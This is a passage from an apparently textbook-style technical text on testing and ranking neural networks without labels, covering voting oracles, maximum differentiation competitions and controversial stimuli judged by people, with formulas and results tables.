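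| Ask a stronger reference model | Access to the model and a fee or computing time per input | It may be weak on unusual inputs |
| Ask people | Usually two or three people per input | They may disagree, lack expertise or make mistakes |

Weighting votes by confidence is a poor choice for DeepXplore's inputs because the search itself changes the networks' confidence. It makes the other networks more confident and often leaves the chosen network barely past its decision boundary. In the example where A is outvoted, A's confidence in "not *c*" is only 52.5%, while B and C give *c* probabilities of 98.4% and over 99.9%, so A would still lose a weighted vote.

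Weighting by skill avoids this problem if the tester estimates skill on inputs that did not come from the search. Hu and colleagues estimate skill without labels, using a method called LaF. It starts from the majority vote, estimates how difficult each input is and how good each network is, and then keeps revising these estimates to make the observed answers as likely as possible. They tested it on 165 networks and nine datasets, and report that it ranked networks better than earlier methods. But LaF scores a network mainly by whether it agrees with the others, so it will underrate a network that alone avoids a common mistake.

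Software engineering research also provides some evidence against simple majorities. Petrić, Bowes and Hall compared classifiers that predict which parts of a program contain defects, and concluded that combining them by rules other than majority voting would probably work best.

Networks left out of the search give better evidence of which network is wrong, because the search did not optimize the inputs to change their outputs. They still need to differ from the tested networks, for example in their training data.

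A single reference model can replace the majority vote if it is much more accurate than the network being tested. Suppose a small network errs on 30% of the altered inputs and the reference on 1%, again with two classes and independent errors. By the formula for two networks, the small one is at fault in 97.7% of their disagreements. If the reference errs on 10% of these inputs, this falls to 79.4%. The tester therefore needs to measure the reference's accuracy on a labelled sample of the altered inputs, because its accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide. This option suits a company that has a large model and wants to test a small one for use on a phone, but it doesn't help a company test its best model.

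Human labels come closest to an independent answer, and they are easy to get for images of digits. They can be wrong, but a vote can help to check them. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) builds on the idea that if many classifiers agree on a label that differs from a person's, the person may have made a mistake. The tester can then ask someone else to check the case.

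### Using votes to decide what people should inspect

Voting is most useful for deciding which inputs people should look at first, because a wrong vote then wastes a few seconds of someone's time instead of producing a false report or a bad training label.

Meng and colleagues used votes in this way to choose which ordinary test images to label. They first ranked the networks by how often each agreed with the majority. They then found the quarter of images that best fitted a pattern in which networks near the top of the ranking agreed with the vote and those near the bottom did not, and labelled a random selection of them. The votes were wrong on many images, but this method still ranked the networks more accurately than labelling images chosen at random. With 35 to 180 labels, the average correlation with the true ranking was 0.87 for CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.71 for random choice.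 For clothing images, the figures were 0.73 and 0.42.

The tester can run each input from a search through several networks that the search did not use, then sort the inputs by the margin of votes against the network under test. If the voters err independently on 30% of two-class inputs, a majority that leads by one vote is right 70% of the time, one that leads by three is right 93% of the time, and one that leads by five is right 99% of the time. These percentages will be lower if the voters tend to make the same errors, but the order may still be useful because people can find confirmed errors quickly by starting with the largest margins.

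A tester can leave close votes undecided. The literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes NV-DNN, a system that uses a majority vote among networks to reject answers that are likely to be wrong. The main difficulty with such systems is setting the rule so that it catches most errors without rejecting too many correct answers. A tester faces the same tradeoff in deciding how close a vote must be to leave it undecided.

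Labeling a random sample of inputs at each vote margin shows how often the majority is right at that margin, without assuming anything about the networks' test accuracy or whether their errors are independent.

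## Comparing models by maximum differentiation

Maximum differentiation (MAD) ranks models, so that a tester can choose among them, by having people judge only the inputs on which the models differ most. It needs far fewer human judgements than the usual method, which scores every model on the same labelled test set. Good models give the same answer to most inputs, so most of those labels don't help rank them.

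The method comes from vision science. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) used it in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* to compare models that predict how good an image looks to people.

### Holding one model's score fixed

Wang and Simoncelli explain the idea with two simple models of contrast. A bright square of luminance *L*₂ lies on a darker background of luminance *L*₁. One model predicts the perceived contrast from the difference, *L*₂ − *L*₁, and the other from the ratio, (*L*₂ − *L*₁)/*L*₁. Suppose the screen can show values from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 40 and a square of 60. The method then produces two pairs of images:

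| Held fixed | Background, square | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10, 30 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Difference | 80, 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 10, 15 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Ratio | 66.7, 100 | 33.3 | 0.50 |

Observers look at each pair and pick the image with more contrast. If they easily tell the top two images apart, the difference model is wrong, because it gives both the same score. If they cannot tell the bottom two apart, the test has not ruled out the ratio model.

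For two models *M*₁ and *M*₂ and a starting image *y*₀, the search solves

maximize *M*₂(*y*) subject to *M*₁(*y*) = *M*₁(*y*₀).

It then minimizes *M*₂ while still holding *M*₁ fixed, and repeats both searches with the models' roles swapped. When *M*₁ is fixed, the whole difference comes from *M*₂, whereas in DeepXplore's search either side can account for most of the gain.

A photograph has too many pixels to solve this by hand, so Wang and Simoncelli use gradients. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the gradients of the two models, a step along *G*₂ raises *M*₂ fastest but usually changes *M*₁ too. The program therefore removes the part of *G*₂ that lies along *G*₁:

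*G* = *G*₂ − [(*G*₂ · *G*₁) / (*G*₁ · *G*₁)] *G*₁.

With two pixels, let *G*₂ = (3, 1) and *G*₁ = (1, 1). Then *G* = (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 1) = (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same small amount raises *M*₂ and leaves *M*₁ unchanged. Longer steps move *M*₁ slightly away from its fixed value, so after each step the program corrects the image slightly along *M*₁'s gradient. It stops when the image hardly changes.

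### Mean squared error against structural similarity

Wang and Simoncelli applied the method to two measures of how much a distorted image differs from the original. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which both researchers had helped to develop, compares small patches *x* and *y* by their average brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σₓᵧ:

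SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + *C*₁)(2σₓᵧ + *C*₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + *C*₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + *C*₂)].

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. For a patch with an average brightness of 100 and a variance of 100, brightening every pixel by 10 gives an MSE of 100 but lowers SSIM only to about 0.995. Random noise with the same MSE would lower SSIM to about 0.72.

In one example, the searches started from a photograph with added noise, at an MSE of 1,024. With MSE held fixed, one image looked very good and the other lost much of the original's structure. With SSIM held fixed, both images had obvious flaws, but those in one were concentrated in a few places and looked worse. Both measures therefore failed, though to different degrees.

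To compare the two models' failures, Wang and Simoncelli made 200 pairs of images from ten photographs and ten noise levels. Five observers, one of them an author, judged each pair twice. At low noise, nobody could tell the images in a pair apart. At higher levels, the observers agreed on which of two images with equal MSE looked better but disagreed when the images had equal SSIM. Wang and Simoncelli concluded that SSIM was the better model.

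When observers split evenly between two images, the images may look equally good to them, or they may see a clear difference and disagree about which is worse. The second explanation fits the images with equal SSIM at high noise levels, so SSIM matched average opinion there but not what each person saw.

A pair of images that look the same is also weak evidence for the fixed model, because gradient search may have stopped before reaching the most extreme images. A pair that looks different is evidence against the model even if the search stopped early.

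Researchers still use this form of the method. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) applies it to LASI and a rival measure, LPIPS, which compares images by their features in a trained network.

### Choosing pairs from a collection

Gradient search needs models whose gradients are easy to compute, and it compares only two models at a time. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2016) avoided both limits by selecting images from a large collection. They started with 4,744 good photographs, made 20 distorted copies of each using compression, blur and noise, and compared 16 models of image quality.

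Each model in turn is the defender, and the other 15 are attackers. The program finds all images to which the defender gives about the same score. From these, each attacker supplies the two images that it scores highest and lowest. With six levels of quality, this gives

16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs.

Comparing every possible pair in the collection would have required about five billion judgements. The number of judgements used, 1,440, would stay the same if the collection were a thousand times larger.

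For example, SSIM and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, both scored images from 0 to 100. Two images with an MS-SSIM score of 30 had SSIM scores of 53 and 13, but looked about equally good. Two others with an SSIM score of 30 had MS-SSIM scores of 78 and 13, and looked very different in quality. Both results favour MS-SSIM.

Thirty-one people rated each pair on a scale from −100 to 100. A model's aggressiveness as an attacker is the average preference for the images it scored higher. Its resistance as a defender is 100 minus the average size of the preference. If people prefer the attacker's higher-scored image by 60, the attacker gets 60 and the defender gets 40. If they prefer the other image by 60, the attacker gets −60 but the defender still gets 40, because the two images did not look equally good.

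MS-SSIM came first on both measures. Models trained on human ratings generally did poorly, although they had done well on existing test sets. Ma and colleagues suspect that these models overfitted to the small sets of rated images available for training.

The charts also appear to rank PSNR, a rescaled form of MSE, above SSIM, which reverses the order that Wang and Simoncelli found. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the group ranking combines contests with 15 rivals and uses different distortions. Still, the reversal means that a model's rank can depend on its opponents and on the images available.

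### The competition between ImageNet classifiers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, adapted the method to classifiers, which output a class instead of a score. They call their version maximum discrepancy, and link it to McKeeman's differential testing. It works in five steps:

1. **Collect unlabelled images.** They downloaded 168,000 photographs from the website Flickr, covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All had been uploaded after 2013, to avoid overlap with ImageNet.
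2. **Measure each disagreement.** Confusing two breeds of dog is a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a watermelon. The distance between two answers therefore depends on where they sit in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.
3. **Select images.** For each pair of classifiers, they took the 30 images with the largest distances. Both classifiers had to be at least 80% confident, and they limited how many images could share a predicted class.
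4. **Ask people.** Five graduate students answered two questions about each image: does it contain what one classifier named, and does it contain what the other named?
5. **Combine the results.** They turned the classifiers' accuracies on each set of 30 images into a single ranking.

The WordNet distance adds up the links on the shortest path between two classes. Each link counts half as much as a link one level higher. Suppose two classes lie four levels below the top, and a link from the top level counts as 1. If their paths meet only at the top, the distance is 2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛) = 3.75. If they share a parent on the third level, it is 2 × ⅛ = 0.25.

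To combine the results, the program builds a table of ratios, dividing one classifier's accuracy on each pair's images by the other's. If A is right on 20 images and B on 10, the entry for A against B is 2 and the entry for B against A is ½. The table's principal eigenvector gives every classifier a score. With only A and B, the scores are ⅔ and ⅓.

Eleven classifiers form 55 pairs, so at 30 images per pair, people had to label 1,650 images, about 1% of the collection. Adding another classifier would require labelling 330 more. Exactly one classifier of the pair was right on 53.5% of the labelled images, and neither was right on 13.6%.

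In the remaining 32.9%, both classifiers were right because the photograph contained both objects, so their confident disagreement revealed no error. Choosing the largest distances probably raised this share, since different objects in one picture are often far apart in WordNet.

The final order was close to the order of accuracy on ImageNet:

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy rank | MAD rank |
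|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.44% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48% | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74% | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.51% | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.30% | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.85% | 6 | 6 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.40% | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101 | 78.19% | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36% | 10 | 9 |
| ResNet34 | 73.31% | 11 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89, though the ranks in their table give 0.87. PNASNet's rank changed the most, falling from third to seventh. VGG16BN also finished ahead of ResNet101, which is four percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

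A change of one place in the ranking may be due to chance. Each classifier was compared with others on 300 images, and on average only about 160 of these had a single winner. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking was fairly stable once they used more than 15 images per pair, but they compared it with the ranking from 30 images, which included the same images.

The images also revealed some causes of error that an accuracy figure would not have shown. Some classifiers confidently labeled underwater scenes "snorkel" and pictures of toast "toaster", although the images contained neither object.

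### Separating many models near one image

Comparing every pair takes much more work as the number of models grows. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for just two small changes to an image that separate a whole group of models.

They measure how strongly each model's internal response changes when a small distortion is added to the image. If *d*ₙ(*u*) is the sensitivity of model *n* to distortion *u*, the search chooses *u* and *v* to maximize the variance across models of

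log [*d*ₙ(*u*) / *d*ₙ(*v*)].

Suppose three models have ratios of 4, 1 and ¼. An experimenter can add each distortion to the image at increasing strength until people notice it. If people notice *u* at a quarter of the strength they need for *v*, their ratio is 4, which matches the first model.

Comparing 16 models in pairs, with two distortions per pair, would take 240 distortions. The principal distortions method needs only two, or eight in total if the experimenter discards the worse half of the models after each round until one is left.

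Feather and colleagues compared two older image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on 100 images. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in detailed or textured areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. Training on images with altered textures did not remove this difference. When they added versions trained to resist adversarial examples, the distortions separated the networks by type of training instead of by architecture.

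These measurements hold only for very small changes to one image, so they do not show how the models differ on larger changes. Feather and colleagues have also not yet measured how visible the distortions are to people, so their results do not show which model is closest to human vision.

### Later applications of selection

Selection is most useful where labels are slow to produce. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) applied it to ten segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Labeling images for this task means outlining objects, and outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it.

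Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. (Some of the same researchers had already used the method on language models themselves.) For two responses *a*₁ and *a*₂ to the same prompt, they measured the disagreement between reward models A and B as

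|[*s*ᴬ(*a*₁) − *s*ᴬ(*a*₂)] − [*s*ᴮ(*a*₁) − *s*ᴮ(*a*₂)]|,

where *s* is a model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They took the ten largest disagreements for each pair of models, 450 in all, and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better response. On a sample of 200, its choices matched the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

The value can be large even when both reward models score the same response higher. For example, if A scores *a*₁ higher by 0.9 and B scores it higher by 0.1, the value is 0.8. The program gives neither model a point in such cases.

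The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard test with fixed questions, and was more stable over five runs than a ranking based on randomly chosen responses. The lowest-ranked model agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its disputed cases. Because the competition picked cases where the model differed sharply from its rivals, this figure doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary responses.

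### Synthesis or selection

*Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021), a review, treats synthesis and searching a collection as two ways to solve the same problem. In practice they find different failures:

| | Synthesis | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Usually gradients of both models | Outputs only |
| Images | May look unnatural | As natural as the collection |
| Rare failures | Can reach images that nobody has photographed | Finds only what the collection holds |
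| Main cost besides human judgements | A separate search for each image | Running every model on the whole collection |

Suppose a model makes a certain mistake on one photograph in a million. A random collection of 168,000 photographs has only about a 15% chance of containing an example. Gradient search might construct one directly, but the result may not resemble the images the model will receive in use. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues (2020), in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, add that it is hard to keep synthesized images within a particular domain. A tester who selects from existing photographs can restrict the test to road scenes, for example, by collecting only those.

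### Why the best average model can lose

A ranking from extreme cases measures something different from average accuracy. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 1% of a million images and B on 5%. A's mistakes are severe, such as calling a church a fountain, while B only confuses similar breeds of dog. The 30 images with the largest WordNet distances will then all be A's mistakes, so B wins 30 to 0 even though A makes a fifth as many errors.

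Ma and colleagues recognize such a model in the group competition by its high aggressiveness and low resistance. It is aggressive because it is right on most of the images selected to expose errors in other models, but its resistance is low because comparisons with those models can expose its few weak spots.

The two kinds of ranking can still agree. On CSIQ, a set of 866 distorted images with human ratings, Ma and colleagues found that the group rankings correlated at 0.95 and 0.94 with a ranking by average error. But the group rankings on CSIQ correlated at only 0.62 and 0.73 with the group rankings on Ma and colleagues' own, much larger collection. The choice of images thus affected the rankings more than the choice between extreme cases and averages did, though a set as small as CSIQ may not contain very extreme cases.

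A tester who wants the model with the best average accuracy can still save labels by using disagreements, but should choose them at random. If every input has one right answer, then

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = share where only A is right − share where only B is right.

Only inputs that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy between models A and B, and the models disagree on all of those inputs. Suppose A and B disagree on 10% of a collection, and people label a random sample of those disagreements. If A is right on 50% of the sample, B on 30% and neither on 20%, then A is more accurate on the collection by about 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.30), or 2 percentage points.

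*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, which chooses each input to label by how much the label is likely to help identify the best model. CODA uses both agreement and disagreement among the models, and updates its estimate of which one is best as labels come in. On 26 tasks, it cut the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

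## Controversial stimuli judged by people

A controversial stimulus is an input for which two models confidently give incompatible answers. Researchers build or select such inputs, show them to people, and use their answers as the test oracle. Golan and colleagues used this method in 2020 to find out which image classifiers come closest to human recognition. A search for controversial stimuli pushes both models towards different answers at once, whereas maximum differentiation holds one model's score fixed.

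A network counts as wrong here if its answer differs from what people see. This standard is reasonable for handwriting, because people decide what counts as a 7, but it would be a poor one for malware.

### The controversiality score

Suppose the search is trying to make network A detect class *a* and network B detect class *b*. The score of an image is

*c* = min{*p*ᴬ(*a*), 1 − *p*ᴬ(*b*), *p*ᴮ(*b*), 1 − *p*ᴮ(*a*)},

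where *p*ᴬ(*a*) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains class *a*. The ten probabilities need not add up to 1, so a network can detect two digits in one image. The score is high only if A detects *a* and not *b*, while B detects *b* and not *a*. Here are three cases with *a* = 3 and *b* = 7:

| Case | *p*ᴬ(3) | *p*ᴬ(7) | *p*ᴮ(7) | *p*ᴮ(3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks detect a 7 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
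| A detects a 3, B detects a 7 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| A detects both digits, B detects a 7 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The last case shows why the score needs four terms. The smaller of *p*ᴬ(3) and *p*ᴮ(7) is 0.88, but the networks agree that the image contains a 7.

This score is hard to optimize directly. At any moment, the minimum depends on only one of the four terms, so a step that raises it may lower the other three. Golan and colleagues therefore replaced each probability *p* with its logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which does not flatten out when *p* is close to 0 or 1, and the minimum with a smooth version:

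−log Σ exp(−α*l*ᵢ).

The *l*ᵢ are the logits of the four terms, and α sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. If the logits are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the smallest gets 53% of the gradient weight when α is 1, and over 99.9% when α is 10. The search used an α of 1, then 10, then 100, so it first improved all four terms together and then concentrated on the weakest.

Networks are often overconfident, and an overconfident network would reach a high score too easily. The researchers therefore calibrated each network before the search by rescaling its logits, which changed its confidence but not its most probable class.

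Golan and colleagues started their searches from noise, whereas Pei and colleagues started from real images. If a search starts from a picture of a 7 and people see a 7 at the end, they may only be seeing what is left of the seed, but any recognizable shape that emerges from random pixels must come from the networks. Starting from noise also makes it clear when a network's gradient is useless, because the search then cannot produce an image that the network classifies confidently. With a real seed, the same failure could be mistaken for robustness. As a check, the researchers repeated some searches from pictures of 3s, 7s and 8s, and the same networks came closest to people's judgments.

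A search can also fail because no controversial image exists, as when both networks assign exactly the same images to the two classes. The researchers retried weak results up to five times from new noise and discarded images that scored below 0.75.

### Nine digit classifiers

In the first experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine networks trained on MNIST. For each of the 36 pairs of networks, they searched for a controversial image for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits. They selected 20 images per pair of networks, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary test images. Thirty observers then rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. Observers could give several digits a high rating or give every digit zero.

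Six of the networks were discriminative classifiers, which learn only to map images to labels. Generative classifiers instead learn what images of each class look like and choose the class that best accounts for a given image. One of them, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), has a separate VAE for each digit. Another, Gaussian KDE, measures how close an image's pixels are to those of the training images of each digit.

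The table gives the average correlation between each network's probabilities and the observers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Network | Test error | Ordinary digits | Controversial images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.919 | 0.434 | 0.516 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.592 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.921 | 0.490 | 0.567 |
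| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.921 | 0.439 | 0.541 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on change per pixel | 1.47% | 0.890 | 0.459 | 0.538 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 1.07% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.623 |
| Capsule network, judged by its reconstructions | 0.29% | 0.912 | 0.566 | 0.643 |
| Gaussian KDE | 3.21% | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| ABS | 1.00% | 0.779 | 0.671 | 0.699 |

The two generative networks matched people's judgments worst on ordinary digits but best on controversial images, even though one of them, Gaussian KDE, makes about thirteen times as many errors on the test set as the capsule network.

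The two rows for the capsule network are the most informative comparison, because both use the same trained network. The usual version takes the answer from the output layer, while the other reconstructs the image as each of the ten digits and chooses the digit with the best reconstruction. This change alone raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566.

Many of the images made to divide two discriminative networks were unrecognizable to people, which counts against both networks but does not help to rank them. This was true even for the network trained on four non-digits for every digit. Images made to divide a discriminative network from a generative one were almost always readable as the digit that the generative network had detected. Apparently, the search had to draw a real digit for the generative network to detect it, whereas the discriminative network would detect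 a digit in almost anything.

Golan and colleagues also checked two other explanations for the success of ABS. Training ten small VGG networks, one per digit, brought no visible improvement, so having a separate network for each digit did not explain it. A classifier built on features learned from ImageNet photographs did not match people's judgments more closely either.

No network can match every observer, because observers differ. The noise ceiling is the best score a network could reach given those differences, and researchers usually estimate it as a range. Golan and colleagues estimated the lower bound by predicting each observer's ratings from the average of everyone else's, and the upper bound by computing the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could achieve. All nine networks scored significantly below the lower bound, so even ABS missed much of what the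 observers had in common.

### Seven classifiers of small photographs

The second experiment used seven networks trained on CIFAR-10. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, each time with 420 new controversial images, 60 ordinary photographs and 30 new observers. The results were almost identical, so the table combines them:

| Network | Test error | Ordinary photographs | Controversial images | All images |
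|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.37% | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.302 |
| Wide-ResNet | 6.22% | 0.795 | 0.162 | 0.268 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.66% | 0.812 | 0.208 | 0.274 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on change per pixel | 12.97% | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.387 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 18.38% | 0.622 | 0.337 | 0.373 |
| Gaussian KDE | 61.21% | 0.133 | 0.080 | 0.114 |
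| Joint Energy Model (JEM) | 9.71% | 0.827 | 0.351 | 0.434 |

JEM, which had the highest overall score, is a hybrid model trained both to classify photographs correctly and to assign real photographs a high likelihood. It has the same architecture as Wide-ResNet, but its correlation with human judgments on controversial images is more than twice as high. Training may not explain the whole gain, because JEM also adjusts each image in 20 small steps before classifying it.

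On controversial images alone, JEM was not significantly better than the two adversarially trained networks. It led overall because it also did well on ordinary photographs. The overall scores depend heavily on the researchers' choice of images, since seven of every eight were controversial. With only ordinary photographs, VGG-16 would have ranked first. Gaussian KDE came last on both kinds of image, so a generative method does not help if it models photographs badly. Every network again fell short of the noise ceiling.

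The instructions also affect how far one can trust these ratings. In pilot runs, some people gave zero to every category when an image looked unnatural. The researchers then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25% to any category the image reminded them of, and offered a bonus for spotting objects that were hard to recognize. These instructions are useful for ranking networks but unsuitable for checking whether an image is valid, because they encourage people to find objects that may not be there.

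### Judging how different two faces look

The method also works for judgements that don't involve sorting things into classes. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that predict how different two faces look. The six networks had the same design but were trained for different tasks. One classified objects, two identified people, and two compressed and rebuilt pictures of faces. The sixth learned inverse rendering, which means working out the settings a graphics program used to draw a face.

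A network's predicted difference between two faces was the squared distance between its internal responses to them. Participants arranged six pairs of faces at a time from "identical" to "maximally different", and the researchers measured how well each network's predicted order matched theirs.

To choose the faces, the search treated each network's predictions in turn as if they were the human answers. It then scored how well those answers were predicted by a second copy of that network, trained from different starting weights, and by each rival network. The gap *g* was the copy's score minus the best rival's. The search maximized the average of −*e*⁻¹⁰ᵍ over the networks. A gap of 0.3 contributes −0.05, a gap of 0 contributes −1, and a gap of −0.1, where a rival predicts better than the copy, contributes −2.7. The objective therefore rose most when the search corrected cases in which the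 experiment would have picked the wrong network.

Thirty participants judged each of three sets of faces. No network predicted their judgments significantly better than all the others on random pairs, or on a systematic set in which the differences ranged evenly from none to very large. People's answers to the systematic set were very consistent and all six networks came close to the noise ceiling, so a researcher who tested only one network would have thought it nearly perfect. On the controversial set, the inverse-rendering network was significantly better than the other five, and a second controversial set gave the same result.

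The researchers acknowledged that this network had an advantage, because the test faces came from the same face generator it had learned to invert. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, showed that this advantage mattered. It tested six networks trained for the same purposes with 864 participants and 72 sets of faces, half random and half controversial.

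On controversial pairs of synthetic faces seen from the front, four networks performed better than the other two, so the inverse rendering network was no longer the only one in first place. When the head turned, it tied for first with a network that compressed and rebuilt photographs. On photorealistic faces from a different generator, the object classifier and a network that identified people from photographs performed best. Across all the sets, the inverse rendering network, the network that identified people from photographs and the object classifier tied for first, but all three were well below the noise ceiling.

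Controversial pairs usually widened the differences between networks without changing their ranking much, but switching to a different face generator did change it. Random pairs were sometimes enough to tell the networks apart. On random photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people from photographs matched people's judgments better than all five rivals. A tester should therefore try a more varied set of ordinary inputs first, and repeat any optimized comparison with a second generator before trusting the result.

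### Four adversarially robust classifiers

In the 2020 experiments, searches for images that two adversarially trained networks would classify differently often produced unrecognizable images. Such images do not show whether the networks draw the line between lions and golden retrievers where people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by searching the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, instead of changing pixels.

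The four ImageNet classifiers compared were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, all trained to keep the same answer when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. They classified 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong attack.

BigGAN usually makes an image from 128 random numbers and a class. In this search, two more numbers set the mixture of the two target classes. The search method, CMA-ES, needs only the classifiers' outputs:

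1. Draw 22 sets of 130 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Turn each set into an image and run it through both classifiers.
3. Shift and reshape the distribution towards the sets that scored best.
4. Repeat until progress stops, or for at most 500 rounds.

The score to minimize was

−log *p*ᴬ(*a*) − log *p*ᴮ(*b*).

Raising one probability from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this score as much as raising the other from 0.1 to 1, so the same increase in probability lowers the score more for the classifier that is further from its target. The researchers also limited how extreme the 128 random numbers could be, to keep the images typical of BigGAN.

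The researchers used eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship, which form 56 ordered pairs. For every pair of classifiers and ordered pair of classes, they ran at least eight searches and kept the three images on which the less confident classifier was most confident. Six pairs of classifiers gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, so every image received ten judgements. Participants had to choose one of the two target classes and say whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

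| Prediction of a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A targeted classifier, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four classifiers, on images made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| One other participant, on all images | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants, on the targeted images | 85.0% to 86.8% |

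The lower bound of the noise ceiling is the accuracy of predicting each participant's choice from the majority choice of the other nine. If eight of ten people choose "lion", the majority of the other nine is "lion" for every participant, so eight of the ten predictions are correct. With a five-to-five split, each participant's choice is in the minority among the other nine, so every prediction is wrong.

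The upper bound includes the participant's own vote and scores a tie as half right. The two bounds differ only on ties. They were 85.9% and 88.1% over all the images, so people must have split evenly on about 4.4% of the images, or about 44. On the rest, most people preferred one class, so one of the two targeted classifiers had chosen the class that most people rejected.

### Whether the design forced a result near 50%

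The two targeted classifiers always made opposite choices, and participants had only those two options. Each answer therefore matched exactly one of the two, so the four classifiers' agreement with participants had to average exactly 50%, however well or poorly the classifiers modeled human vision.

The design did not force each classifier to score close to 50%. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating participants who chose according to one classifier's preferences, with enough random variation to make them as inconsistent as real people. That classifier agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on images made to target it. A classifier that captured the average person's preferences would thus have scored far above the other three, which would have averaged about 38%.

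None of the four classifiers had a significantly larger share of the human answers than the classifier it was paired with. The shares within each pair lay between 42.1% and 57.9%. With only 168 images per pair, even the widest split was not significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

No classifier stood out as agreeing best with people, even on images where all ten participants agreed with each other (45.3% to 54.5% agreement with the classifiers) or on answers that participants marked as certain (48.0% to 52.6%). Participants' confusion therefore cannot explain the result. On a finer measure that gives more weight to confident choices, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, agreed weakly with people, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

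People's answers identified the faulty classifier on nearly every image, but the classifiers were wrong about equally often. A single image that ViT-B got wrong is therefore almost no evidence that ViT-B is worse than the other classifier.

The experiment also had no "neither" option. Some images were hard to describe, and people could have agreed on "container ship" because an image was mostly blue, without seeing a ship. High agreement among participants shows that the choice between the two labels was meaningful, but not that every image was a valid picture of one of the classes.

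### Targeted and non-targeted networks

The search pushes a targeted network towards a particular answer, but a non-targeted network only classifies the finished image. The four classifiers scored 64.6% to 72.0% when they were not targeted, which suggests that much of their failure when targeted came from weaknesses specific to each network.

Targeting also makes the comparison with people unfair in one respect. Individual people may have hidden weaknesses too, but nobody searched for images that would mislead a particular participant. Comparing people with non-targeted networks is fairer because the images were not optimized to mislead either group. The 17 non-targeted classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap of 14 percentage points is therefore stronger evidence of a general difference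 from human vision than the results near 50%.

Even these scores do not estimate accuracy on ordinary photographs. At least one robust classifier had already disagreed with most people on every image, except where people were evenly split, and similar classifiers may make similar mistakes.

The 17 scores are also relevant to using outside networks to decide which of two disagreeing networks is wrong. An outside network avoids the bias of a vote among the targeted networks, but here it would have disagreed with a given person about a third of the time. Choosing a larger, more accurate or more robust network would not reliably have helped, because none of these properties correlated significantly with agreement with people.

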